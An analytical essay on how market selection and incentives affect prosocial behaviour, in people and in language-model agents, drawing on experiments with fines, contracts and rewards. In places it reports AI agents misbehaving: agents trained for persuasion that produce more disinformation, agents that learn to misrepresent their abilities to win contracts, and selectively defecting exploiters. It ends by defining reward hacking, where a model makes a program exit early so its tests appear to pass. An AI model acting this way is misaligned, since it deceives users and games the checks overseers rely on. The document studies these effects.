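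When firms compete on price, Fershtman and Judd found the opposite. Each owner gains by paying its manager less for an extra sale than the profit from that sale. The manager is then slower to undercut the rival, and the rival keeps its price high too. An operator might therefore choose a gentler agent out of self-interest, but its customers would pay higher prices.

In the running prisoner's dilemma, an operator gains nothing by deploying an agent that cooperates with everyone, since a self-interested partner defects anyway. The operator could gain from an agent that visibly cooperates only with partners that will cooperate in return. In every version, the other side has to know what the agent is like, so secretly changing the prompt would remove the advantage.

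### Simulated selection among language models

Tewolde and colleagues applied replicator dynamics to the six models in CoopEval. They started with equal shares of each model, made the higher-earning ones more common over 1,000 steps, and then recalculated the average score on the same 0-to-1 scale.

| Mechanism | Score with equal shares | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
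| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, selection removed the more cooperative agents, such as GPT-4o, and lowered everyone's payoff, as in the running example. Selection produced almost full cooperation when a mechanism was in place. The researchers did not run selection with the reputation mechanism, because partners changed every round and it wasn't possible to build a meaningful table of how each model fares against every other model.

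Under contracts, selection also made shrewdness less rewarding. The score of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning fell from 1.138, when all six models were equally common, to 0.999 against the final population. The score of the "overly nice" Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.557 to 0.798, which Tewolde and colleagues attribute to the decline of models that occasionally defected. Claude still earned less than the best models, so selection hadn't begun to favour it.

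These runs show that cooperation can survive selection, but cooperation doesn't necessarily reflect a prosocial disposition. Every model was instructed to maximise its own points, and agents that couldn't work out how to use the rules did badly whether or not they were prosocial. The simulation also included only six existing models, so nobody could introduce an agent designed to exploit a contract.

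Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) in which new strategies did appear. Agents played a repeated donation game for ten generations. After each generation, the half that earned more survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among those built on Gemini 1.5. But Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that some of the change may have come from how the models rewrote their strategies, not from which agents survived.

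### How selection can remove a trait nobody priced

Pilgrim and colleagues dealt with that problem by adding a control group. They had 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents with slightly different prompts solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. In two of the three conditions, new agents replaced those that ran out of money, using reworded copies of the most profitable agents' prompts. In the control group, the researchers removed and copied agents at random.

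| What cost the agents money | Accuracy in round 1, % | Accuracy in round 25, % |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 37 | 94 |
| Output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) | 37 | 10 |
| Nothing; removal was random | 38 | 67 |

The rise in the control group wasn't statistically significant and was in the opposite direction from the collapse under token charges, so rewording alone can't explain the collapse. The model needed to write out its working to get the answers right, so a market that favoured short answers also favoured wrong ones. By the end, one prompt included the line "Silence is mandatory". No agent was pursuing its own interest, since none received any feedback or knew how the market paid.

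The agents didn't interact, so the experiment isn't a direct test of prosociality. But being considerate can also take effort. On the engineer's cluster, an agent that checks whether it can trim a job will often write more text than an agent that submits the job immediately. Firms that choose the cheapest agent could therefore select against considerate ones without noticing.

Developers can also put a model under competitive pressure without replacing it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each text, 20 simulated people chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model on the winner. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments.

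Harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. Under the second method, the share of Qwen3-8B's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. In the one exception, Llama 3.1 8B's share fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. Many of the relative increases are small in absolute terms. For example, a 14 per cent increase in Llama's misleading sales pitches was a rise from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. The gains in persuasion carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

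El and Zou regard the harm as a consequence of competitive success, but one of their results doesn't fit that explanation. Training Qwen on winning sales pitches raised its win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet the share of misleading pitches rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the increase comes from competition rather than from further training of any kind. The results are still reason to doubt that a trained disposition will stay fixed while a developer optimises the model for sales.

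### Newcomers and deliberate exploiters

Suppose a selfish agent joins nine agents that always cooperate, and they pair up at random. The newcomer earns 5 points a round and the others average 2.67, so an operator comparing results would copy the newcomer. Now suppose each pair has a four-in-five chance of playing another round after each one, and the nine stop cooperating with anyone who defects. The newcomer then averages 9 points from each partner and the others average about 13.8, so an operator would do better to copy one of them.

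In Li and Shirado's mixed groups, o1 profited from GPT-4o's contributions, which fits the first case. Because the groups' membership was fixed, the results show a selfish agent's advantage but not whether operators would copy that agent.

Ordinary selection depends on how an agent performs on average, whereas an adversary looks for the best opportunity to defect. For example, a platform might have 100 equally common kinds of transaction, where an agent that defects loses 1 point in 99 of them and gains 50 in the other. An agent that always defects loses about half a point per transaction on average, so operators will stop using it. An adversary will build an agent that defects only in the one kind where it gains. Operators might eventually discover that strategy by copying and tinkering, but an adversary can start with it.

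Pilgrim and colleagues cite work by Ying and others (2026) that comes closer to this kind of search. In that work, agents bidding for contracts reflected on their results and rewrote their own instructions. They learned to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

An adversary that aims to damage a rival's business may not need a profit. Rules that make cooperation profitable on average will therefore keep ordinary operators cooperating but may not stop an attacker. To guard against attackers, the engineer needs to limit what any one agent can take or break, and considerate agents need to be able to refuse a partner.

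### Why prosocial agents may depend on rules

In the running example, a fine of 3 points for each defection makes cooperators earn more than defectors whatever the mix of the two, so selection removes defectors. But a self-interested agent that obeys the rule earns the same 3 points as a prosocial one, so selection favors neither.

Prosocial agents are still at a disadvantage where the rules don't apply. In the software project with hidden effort, if 90 per cent of agents work hard, they average 2.62 points under the earlier payoffs, while slackers average 2.90. One step of replicator dynamics reduces the hard workers' share to 89.0 per cent, compared with 84.1 per cent for cooperators when open defection went unpunished. The decline stops when hard workers make up one third of the agents, because slackers then mostly meet other slackers and earn no more than hard workers.

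With these payoffs, the contract greatly reduces what operators lose through their agents' goodwill and keeps some goodwill in the population indefinitely. If slacking earned more even among slackers, hard workers would eventually disappear, though slowly if the advantage were small. Rules can protect cooperation without goodwill wherever conduct is visible, but work that nobody can check still requires prosocial agents. Because goodwill is unlikely to last on an open platform without rules, Huang and colleagues' case for prosocial agents also supports using the kind of mechanism Tewolde and colleagues tested.

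Hendrycks also recommends combining careful design of agents' motives with constraints on their actions and institutions that encourage cooperation. Operator liability is a good example of such an institution, because it makes operators pay for the harm their agents do to others, which lowers the earnings they compare when choosing between agents.

### Field data that would settle the question

The Price equation, a general formula for how a trait changes in a population, shows what researchers would need to measure. For the average λ, it is

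change in average λ = Cov(λ, *n*) / *N* + E[*n* × *d*] / *N*

Here *n* is the number of successors an agent has in the next period, counting the agent itself if its operator keeps it, and *N* is the average of *n*. The change *d* is the successors' average λ minus the original agent's λ. The first term measures selection and is negative if agents with more goodwill leave fewer successors. The second term measures changes within a line of agents, for example when a developer updates a model or an operator edits a prompt.

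A marketplace could collect most of this from its own records. Each month it would need to log every agent's model, prompt, operator and earnings, and whether the operator kept, copied or replaced the agent. Researchers could then estimate λ by testing saved copies, ideally on realistic tasks that the agents could not recognize as tests. They would also need to compare agents of similar capability, since a kind agent might lose customers because it was slow.

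The most useful comparison would be between similar marketplaces that introduced stricter enforcement at different times. If the selection term were clearly negative before the change, a rise to near zero would indicate that the rules were keeping prosocial agents competitive, and no change would indicate that they weren't. A term close to zero even under weak rules would count against the selection argument, at least for that market. Researchers should analyse new accounts separately, because a sudden arrival of defectors that target trusting agents would point to adversaries, while a gradual shift among established operators would point to ordinary selection.

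## How incentives can weaken people's goodwill

Rules can stop selfish agents from outcompeting considerate ones, but they may also make the considerate ones less considerate. In the earlier inspection example, knights who resented suspicion withheld some voluntary effort, which was enough to make inspecting everyone a mistake. Most evidence that incentives can have this effect comes from studies of people.

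*The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) begins with Richard Titmuss's 1970 claim that paying blood donors undermines their sense of civic duty. The economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow, in discussing the claim, both assumed that the effect of a payment simply adds to the effect of altruism. Economists now call this assumption separability. If it holds, a designer can ignore goodwill when setting a fine or a reward, because the incentive will change behaviour by the same amount whether or not people care about others. The assumption fails if the incentive weakens people's goodwill, which is called crowding out, or strengthens it, which is called crowding in.

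### Fines for late parents in Haifa

The best-known evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which closed at 4 p.m. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay with their children. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late arrivals for four weeks and then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came more than ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The money went to the owner, not the teacher who stayed. After 12 weeks the centres dropped the fine without explanation.

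| Period | Late arrivals per week, centres with the fine | Late arrivals per week, other centres |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, rest of the fine | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled at the centres with the fine and stayed high after it ended. At the other centres it hardly changed.

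Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say their data can't rule out either. One is that the fine gave parents information. Their contract didn't mention lateness, so they might have feared that a centre would eventually expel a child whose parents were often late. Parents could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen, so they had no reason to become punctual again when the fine ended. This explanation works even if every parent is perfectly selfish, so the most famous example of crowding out may not involve any loss of goodwill.

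The other explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. This explains why lateness rose, but not why it stayed high after the fine ended and the extra time was free again, so Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity".

Another of their experiments gives this second explanation some support. They paid people a flat fee to answer 50 questions from an IQ test and offered some of them a bonus for each correct answer. Those offered a bonus of a tenth of a shekel did worse than those offered no bonus. They could hardly have learned from the bonus about a penalty they had been fearing, so it probably changed how they saw the task.

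### Payments, minimum requirements and weak rules

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee studied whether Swiss residents would accept a nuclear waste site in their community. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about the research, reports two surveys. Among 305 residents, 50.8 per cent would accept the site without compensation, but only 24.6 per cent would when offered payment. Among 206 residents in the other survey, support fell from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent. The amount offered made no difference.

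These figures are survey answers rather than votes. Residents may also have taken the offer as a sign that the site was dangerous, in which case their civic spirit may not have weakened.

Laboratory experiments can exclude that kind of explanation. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006) gave one player 120 points and let that player pass some to a partner, who received double the amount passed. Beforehand, the partner could impose a minimum transfer or let the player choose freely. When the minimum was 5 points, players gave about 12 on average if the partner imposed it and about 25 if the partner didn't. When it was 20, the difference almost disappeared, because the requirement forced the least generous players to give more. Many of those who gave less when the minimum was imposed said they saw it as a sign of distrust.

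In *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (2000), Juan Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis had groups of eight villagers in rural Colombia decide how much time to spend gathering firewood from an imaginary shared forest. Some groups then faced a limit on that time, with a one-in-sixteen chance that an inspector would check any given person in a round. The limit didn't leave the villagers better off, because they began to choose more like self-interested players. Standard theory had predicted that even this slight threat would help. Groups with no limit whose members could talk to one another did better.

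This result is especially relevant to platforms that can detect only a small share of misconduct. A weak rule can do harm even though it adds some deterrence. The villagers had been holding back voluntarily, and the rule replaced part of that restraint with a penalty they would rarely have to pay.

### Four ways an incentive can weaken goodwill

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, surveyed 50 experiments that could test separability. More than 26,000 people from 36 countries took part. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes identified four mechanisms behind crowding out and estimated what share of the studies fit each one. The shares overlap because some results fit more than one mechanism.

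| Mechanism | How it weakens goodwill | Share of studies, % |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | The incentive reveals that whoever imposed it is greedy or distrustful, or that the task is unpleasant | 29 |
| Moral disengagement | The incentive suggests that this is a situation for pursuing one's own gain | 49 |
| Control aversion | The incentive makes people feel less free, so they resist or lose interest | 25 |
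| Learning | The incentive changes which preferences people acquire over time | 18 |

People can infer bad news from an incentive only if somebody chose it. Moral disengagement, in which people set ethical concerns aside, can occur even when an experimenter with no stake in the game imposes the incentive. Control aversion, in which people resist being controlled, can also occur without a hostile message. In one experiment, children under two eagerly helped an adult reach an object, but after receiving a toy for helping, they helped 40 per cent less often.

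The first three mechanisms depend on the situation, so goodwill should return once the incentive is gone, but learning can have a lasting effect. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe a model in which people tend to adopt whichever type of behaviour pays well or seems common. A subsidy for helping makes generous people better off, but onlookers may think they helped for the money. Suppose 60 per cent of a population is generous and onlookers attribute a third of the generous people's help to the subsidy. Only 40 per cent of the population then appears generous, so conformists who would have become generous become selfish instead. Whether the subsidy does more good than harm depends on how much people care about money and how much they care about fitting in.

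The survey can't show how common crowding out is in everyday life. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes point out that the experiments used social dilemmas and sharing games, where people have goodwill to lose. The results are weak evidence of how incentives affect shopping or hotel cleaning. Most of the experiments also weren't designed to separate the mechanisms, so the shares depend partly on judgement.

### The presence of an incentive and its size

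Crowding out is categorical if the mere presence of an incentive weakens goodwill, and marginal if goodwill falls further as the incentive grows. Crowding out in the Swiss surveys looks categorical, because any offer reduced support and the size of the offer didn't matter.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimated both effects from an experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala, in which 192 German students contributed to a common project. In some groups the highest contributor won a bonus of 12 or 60.

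| Bonus | Best contribution for a selfish player | Actual average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 37.0 |
| 12 | 30 | 38.3 |
| 60 | 50 | 53.1 |

Contributions rose by 43 per cent with the large bonus, but the bonus mostly replaced the students' goodwill instead of adding to it. They gave 12 units more than selfish players would have when there was no bonus, but only 3 more with the large bonus, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. If separability had held, they would have given about 62 units with the large bonus.

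Between the small and the large bonus, each extra unit of bonus raised contributions by 0.31, compared with the 0.42 expected of selfish players. This shortfall of about a quarter is the marginal effect. Extending the same straight line back to a bonus of almost zero gives a contribution of 34.6, which is 2.5 less than with no bonus. This drop, the categorical effect, removes about a fifth of the students' original generosity. This estimate is fragile because it depends on the line staying straight below the smallest bonus tested.

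The experiment also shows why an incentive's apparent success isn't evidence against crowding out. To detect crowding out, researchers have to compare the result with what selfish people would have done and with what the same people would have done with their goodwill intact. Many experiments don't allow those comparisons.

### When an incentive backfires

Bowles and Hwang (2008), in *Social preferences and public economics*, model someone who can contribute to a public project. The person keeps contributing until the cost of a further unit outweighs the motivation to give it. A subsidy affects that motivation directly, because it pays for each unit, and indirectly, by changing the person's values. Their model covers only marginal crowding, and Hwang and Bowles (2014), in *Optimal Incentives with State-Dependent Preferences*, add the categorical kind. In simplified notation, the motivation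 to give one more unit under a subsidy is

motivation = *b* + *s* + (*v* − *k* + *ms*)

Here *b* is the person's own benefit from the project, *s* is the subsidy per unit, and *v* is the motivation that values provide without a subsidy. The loss caused by the subsidy's mere presence is *k*, and *m* is the change in values for each unit of subsidy, which is negative under marginal crowding out. Without a subsidy, motivation is *b* + *v*. Introducing one therefore changes it by

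(1 + *m*)*s* − *k*

The subsidy backfires when this is negative. If there is no categorical effect, that happens only when *m* is below −1, meaning that each unit of subsidy reduces motivation from values by more than one unit. If *m* is above −1, a subsidy backfires when it is smaller than *k*/(1 + *m*). For example, with a *k* of 2 and an *m* of −0.5, a subsidy must exceed 4 to do any good. For the German students, the threshold is a bonus of about 8.

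Incentives can weaken goodwill more in people who start with more of it. Hwang and Bowles assume that both kinds of crowding are proportional to a person's original goodwill, so in their model an entirely selfish person responds to a subsidy exactly as standard theory predicts. They cite experiments in which the more prosocial participants showed more crowding out.

A small fine can backfire in the running prisoner's dilemma too. Suppose two players each value a point for the other at three quarters of a point for themselves. They both cooperate because this weight is above the threshold of two thirds. A fine of 1 point for defecting lowers the threshold to one third, which should make cooperation safer. But if the fine also reduces the weight to a quarter, each will prefer to defect on a cooperative partner, and mutual cooperation will break down. A fine above 2 points would make them cooperate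 even if it destroyed all their goodwill.

### Why crowding out can call for larger incentives

Bowles and Hwang show that when incentives damage goodwill, a planner should use less of them if they backfire, but not necessarily if the damage (crowding out) only makes them less effective. They compare a naive planner, who assumes that incentives don't affect goodwill (separability), with a sophisticated one, who takes crowding out into account.

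Suppose the planner wants residents to complete a first-aid course. A resident needs a motivation of 30 points to finish it, and values alone provide 24. The naive planner offers a subsidy of 6 to fill the gap. But if each point of subsidy weakens the resident's values by half a point, 6 points of subsidy add only 3 points of motivation, and the resident drops out. Ignoring any categorical effect, the planner needs

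*s* = 6 / (1 + *m*)

| Effect of each unit of subsidy on values, *m* | Subsidy needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| −0.25 | 8 |
| −0.5 | 12 |
| −0.75 | 24 |
| −1 or below | No subsidy is enough |

A categorical loss of 2 points would raise the figure for *m* = −0.5 from 12 to 16. The sophisticated planner therefore either pays more than the naive one or pays nothing.

A planner without a fixed target has to weigh two effects of crowding out. It makes each unit of subsidy less productive, which is a reason to use less. It also leaves the project short of contributions, so each additional one may be worth more, which is a reason to use more. The second effect can be larger if the first contributions to a project are much more valuable than later ones. Bowles and Hwang simulated such a case with 10,000 citizens and found that the best subsidy was 0.671 without crowding out and 0.769 when *m* was −0.9.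 The best subsidy peaked when *m* was about −0.91, then fell steeply to zero as crowding out grew stronger. When every contribution was equally valuable, crowding out always reduced the best subsidy.

The larger subsidy didn't make up for the lost goodwill. The average contribution was 0.215 without crowding out and only 0.024 with it. A sophisticated planner does as well as possible when an incentive crowds out values, but would much prefer an incentive that didn't.

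Hwang and Bowles found that a planner has even more reason to pay generously when crowding out is categorical, meaning that the presence of an incentive weakens goodwill by the same amount whatever its size. Raising the subsidy then does no further damage, and each additional unit is as effective as it would be without crowding out. If contributions have diminishing returns, that unit is also worth more, because crowding out has reduced contributions. A token fine or payment may therefore be the worst choice, because it weakens goodwill as much as a large one but has little direct effect.

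All these results concern conduct that the planner can measure and pay for. If a fine weakens goodwill in general, not just towards the conduct it covers, a larger fine could stop open defection in the software project but discourage the careful work that nobody can check.

### Rewards that worked and replications that failed

Blood donation, Titmuss's own example, turned out to support his claim poorly. In *Will There Be Blood?*, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2012) analysed nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and also ran a field experiment. Rewards increased donations, and more valuable rewards increased them further, without raising the share of donors who were ineligible to give. A substantial part of the increase came from donors who would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive without a reward, so the total blood supply grew by less than the results at individual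 drives suggested. Bowles and Hwang cite a smaller experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson that suggests Titmuss may have been right about women but not about men.

Other studies haven't always reproduced the Haifa result either. In online survey experiments, people who imagined being late for day care or under-reporting their income said they would comply more if they faced a fine, and they returned to their earlier answers when the fine was removed. Hypothetical answers are weaker evidence than a field study, but the Swiss evidence is also hypothetical. A large randomised survey in Germany about new power lines came closer to the Swiss result. Offering residents personal compensation reduced their acceptance, while offering money to their community made no difference.

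Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, found an explanation for some of the disagreement. They paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. The contracts had either no fine, a small fine or a fine in proportion to the extra work. Average performance was the same under all three, but the fines strongly reduced performance among prosocial participants, who cared more about others' payoffs, and improved it among selfish ones.

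The average effect can therefore be zero because two large effects cancel out. The same fine could raise or lower cooperation depending on who is in the group, as we would expect under the mixed view, so a replication with more selfish participants could fail even if crowding out is real.

Crowding in occurred in 31 per cent of the studies that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes surveyed. One was a 2004 experiment by Cardenas in which Colombian villagers shared another imaginary resource. Without a fine, they took 44 per cent less than selfish players would have. With a small fine, they took 55 per cent less than selfish players facing the same fine would have. Raising the fine had almost no further effect, so the villagers weren't responding to its cost. Cardenas thought the fine had alerted them to their common interest in the resource.

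### Which features of an incentive matter

The two Colombian studies used similar games and participants, but the penalties had opposite effects on goodwill. People seem to respond to what they think a penalty means at least as much as to its cost.

How people interpret a fine depends partly on who receives the money. In the experiment by Kornhauser and colleagues, the fines that crowded out goodwill went to the partner, so a prosocial participant could regard the payment as fair compensation and leave the work undone without feeling guilty. When the money went to the experimenter instead, the fine increased compliance among prosocial participants. The contract in the running example makes a defector pay its partner 3 points, which people may likewise treat as a price for defecting. That payment is large enough to deter self-interested players, but a smaller one might make considerate people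 feel free to defect.

People also respond to whether the person imposing a penalty seems to be acting fairly. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach, German students could entrust money to a partner. The experimenters tripled it, and the partner decided how much to return. The investors could ask for a certain amount back and threaten a fine if they didn't get it. For any given investment, partners returned less under the threat. They returned the most when an investor could have threatened a fine and chose not to. Only a third of the investors made that choice, and they earned 50 per cent more than those who threatened a fine. A rule that applies to everybody can't show this kind of personal trust, though a regulator can show something like it by starting with persuasion and holding its penalties back.

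Penalties from equals are less likely to look like an attempt to profit. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report crowding in from games in which group members spend their own money to fine those who don't contribute. The fines support a norm that benefits everyone. Having a say in the rules may help as well. Frey (1997), in *From the Price to the Crowding Effect*, argues that the chance to take part in referendums tends to raise Swiss citizens' civic virtue.

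Telling people clearly what they ought to do can change their behavior even when their incentives stay the same. Bowles and Hwang describe experiments by Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova in which players had an official minimum contribution, with rewards for giving more and fines for giving less. The rewards and fines changed at the same constant rate, so moving the minimum didn't change what anyone gained from contributing an extra unit. Players nevertheless gave more when the minimum was higher, partly because they expected others to do so. Bowles and Hwang take this as support for an old argument that prohibiting conduct is better than pricing it at the same expected cost, because people take a prohibition to mean that the conduct is wrong and a price to mean that they may do it if they pay.

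Hospital policy offers a rough comparison outside the laboratory. Norway introduced fines to shorten hospital stays, and stays became longer. England greatly reduced them with a policy that appealed to managers' pride and shame. The two health systems differ in too many other ways for this to be a fair test of fines against reputation, but it suggests that the Haifa result isn't limited to small fines or to parents.

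Bowles and Hwang point out that incentives are safest where people had little motivation to begin with. Where goodwill matters, the evidence favours a penalty that is large enough to deter, is presented with the obligation behind it, has the support of the people it binds, and doesn't enrich whoever imposes it. The Haifa fine had none of these features. It cost less than an hour of babysitting, the notice gave no reason beyond the closing time, the parents had no say, and the money went to the owner.

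## Whether incentives weaken cooperation among language-model agents

The evidence of crowding out is much less direct for language models than for people. To detect it, researchers must start with agents that already cooperate willingly, then add a fine, a payment or monitoring while changing nothing else. They must also measure conduct that the incentive doesn't cover, or remove the incentive and see how the agents behave, because even a self-interested agent will cooperate while the incentive makes cooperation in its interest. None of the experiments below does all of this, so none isolates crowding out, though one contains a pattern that looks like it.

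An incentive could weaken an agent's prosocial disposition in two ways. Within a conversation, a fine or bonus may lead the model to treat the situation differently, for example as a market instead of a shared project, though its weights stay fixed. In training, rewards change the weights, so the effect can last after the incentive is removed and spread to other tasks.

### A bonus for sharing information

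Yadav and colleagues added a payment to their game in which agents could share information for free. An agent earned $1,000 for each piece it truthfully shared, a tenth of what a completed task was worth. Without the payment, a self-interested agent had no reason either to help or to refuse, so even a small payment should have led it to help.

| Model | Tasks completed, no bonus | Tasks completed, bonus | Requests answered, no bonus, % | Requests answered, bonus, % |
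|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.4 | 100.0 | 60.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 137.3 | 45.4 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 137.3 | 52.0 | 62.2 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 123.0 | 94.6 | 103.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 14.2 | 77.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 68.2 | 65.9 | 73.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 162.8 | 108.1 | 126.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 125.8 | 87.7 | 75.4 |

Figures above 100 per cent mean that agents also sent information nobody had requested.

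The bonus nearly tripled o3's output but raised its response rate by less than 9 points. The model was still far from reliable, leaving almost a third of requests unanswered even though answering was free, helped the group and now earned it money.

The most cooperative models matter most here because they have the most cooperation to lose. Gemini 2.5 Pro's output barely changed when it was paid. Claude Sonnet 4 answered fewer requests, as crowding out would predict, but the fall in its output was well within the margin of error. Its response rate fell even further, to 71.3 per cent, when Yadav and colleagues offered no bonus but hid the other agents' earnings and some of the agents' own notes. The payment may therefore not have caused the smaller drop.

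A steady response rate wouldn't have ruled out crowding out either. With the bonus in place, a selfish agent does best by answering every request, so an agent that had lost all its goodwill could behave just like one that had kept it. Withdrawing the bonus partway through would have helped distinguish the two. Every agent also had instructions to cooperate, so any goodwill the bonus could have weakened came at least partly from those instructions.

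### Enforced and unenforced agreements

The pattern that looks like crowding out comes from agents that received neither the selfish nor the prosocial prompt in Huang and colleagues' games with hidden effort. Without a contract, these agents reached the best joint outcome in 9.2 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas and 28.1 per cent of stag hunts. The table shows how often they reached it after negotiating a contract.

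| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, unenforced, % | Prisoner's dilemma, enforced, % | Stag hunt, unenforced, % | Stag hunt, enforced, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 86.0 | 89.3 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.3 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98.0 | 86.7 | 94.7 | 72.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 96.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 59.3 | 80.0 | 92.0 | 87.3 |
| Average | 88.7 | 87.3 | 94.4 | 82.4 |

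A promise that nobody would enforce produced most of the improvement. Scores were lower with enforcement than with the promise alone in nine of the ten comparisons. The prisoner's dilemma average obscures this pattern because Grok gained about 21 points while the other four models lost about 7 on average.

Enforcement had the opposite effect on most agents with the selfish prompt, raising their average from 10 to 39 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and from 17 to 32 per cent in the stag hunt. Kornhauser and colleagues found a similar split among people, with fines improving the performance of selfish participants and reducing that of prosocial ones.

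GPT-5.4 Mini fits the pattern especially well. When told to be selfish, it was the only model that often kept unenforced agreements and the only one that did worse with enforcement. Its score fell from 52 to 38 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and from 49 to 23 per cent in the stag hunt. If enforcement crowded anything out in these games, it was probably the willingness to keep promises, since most of the models showed little other goodwill.

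The comparison can't establish this, because the agents negotiated new contracts in each condition, knowing whether anyone would enforce them, so the contracts themselves may have differed. Huang and colleagues also did not measure how faithfully the enforcing programs followed the agreements. A sample prompt they published tells the agent to "Honor your commitment and follow the agreed terms." If the prompts for enforced contracts left that line out, its absence could explain the lower scores.

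Enforcement may also reduce effort without reducing goodwill, by making slacking more noticeable. Once a contract has settled whether the agents cooperate, effort is the only choice left, and the list of payoffs shows that an agent earns more by slacking if its partner works hard. The margins of error for single models are also wide, reaching 30 points either side for GPT-4o's enforced stag hunts.

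Huang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in a smaller experiment, giving Grok a fixed contract and changing only whether the prompt said it would be enforced. In one-shot games without hidden effort, Grok broke the contract in 27.3 per cent of decisions when it expected no enforcement and 4.0 per cent when it expected some. In the fishing game, where all the agents had the selfish prompt and the contract allowed each only 3 tons a month, the violation rate fell from 84.7 to 51.3 per cent when they expected enforcement.

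The threat of enforcement deterred Grok from breaking the contract. But the contract covered everything the agents could do wrong, so the experiment couldn't show whether enforcement made them less careful about anything else. Grok is also a poor choice for detecting crowding out, because it was the one model that did better with enforcement in the main prisoner's dilemma.

### Offers of money and other rewards

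Offering a language model money can change what it does, even though it can't spend it. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) gave five older models, including GPT-4o, a wide range of tasks and sometimes promised $1,000 for completing them. The promise raised the models' own ratings of their motivation and made them more likely to choose a task over an alternative. Its effects on effort and quality were mixed. The models responded more consistently to discouragement. When told that a task was probably too difficult and that trying hard was pointless, they gave shorter and worse answers.

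In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) offered a much smaller sum, 50 cents for each correct answer. They tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, decoding letters and solving Sudoku puzzles. Accuracy was 68.6 per cent with the offer and 68.1 per cent when models were told there would be no payment. For most combinations of model and task, accuracy differed by no more than two answers in 20, with no consistent direction.

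In Gneezy and Rustichini's similar experiment, by contrast, a tiny bonus made people do worse. But the models' results don't show that they are immune to crowding out. If a model already does its best on every puzzle, an offer of money can't make it try harder, and its wrong answers reflect its ability more than its willingness.

Writing tasks leave more room for effort to vary. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post, describes an experiment in which seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for imaginary competitions. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular cause. The models wrote no better for causes they had earlier said they preferred, such as saving giant pandas, than for ones they had ranked low. Nor did they write better when winning would save 1,000 human lives. They did write better when told to try harder, and worse when the sponsor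 planned to fund something harmful, such as research into bioweapons.

A commenter objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. The reply was that the harmful causes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the writing. This is a reasonable answer, but a model might react to the word "bioweapons" without believing the story.

None of these three studies tested whether a model would give something up for another agent, so they provide little evidence about goodwill. They suggest that models respond more reliably to a prompt's information about the task than to the size of a promised reward, except when a model has been told to pursue the payoff, as with the points in CoopEval. If incentives do crowd out goodwill within a conversation, they may therefore do so mainly because of what models take them to mean, as in one explanation of the Haifa fine. A small fine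 on the cluster might then be enough to make an agent treat abuse of the queue as something it can pay for, though this is still a guess.

### Rewards that change the model

Rewards in training can affect a model even if they mean nothing to it, because training adjusts the weights towards whatever behaviour earned the reward. The best evidence that the effects can spread is a study from the AI company Anthropic, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). Reward hacking means collecting the reward for a task without doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to fix a program might make the program exit early so that its tests appear to pass.

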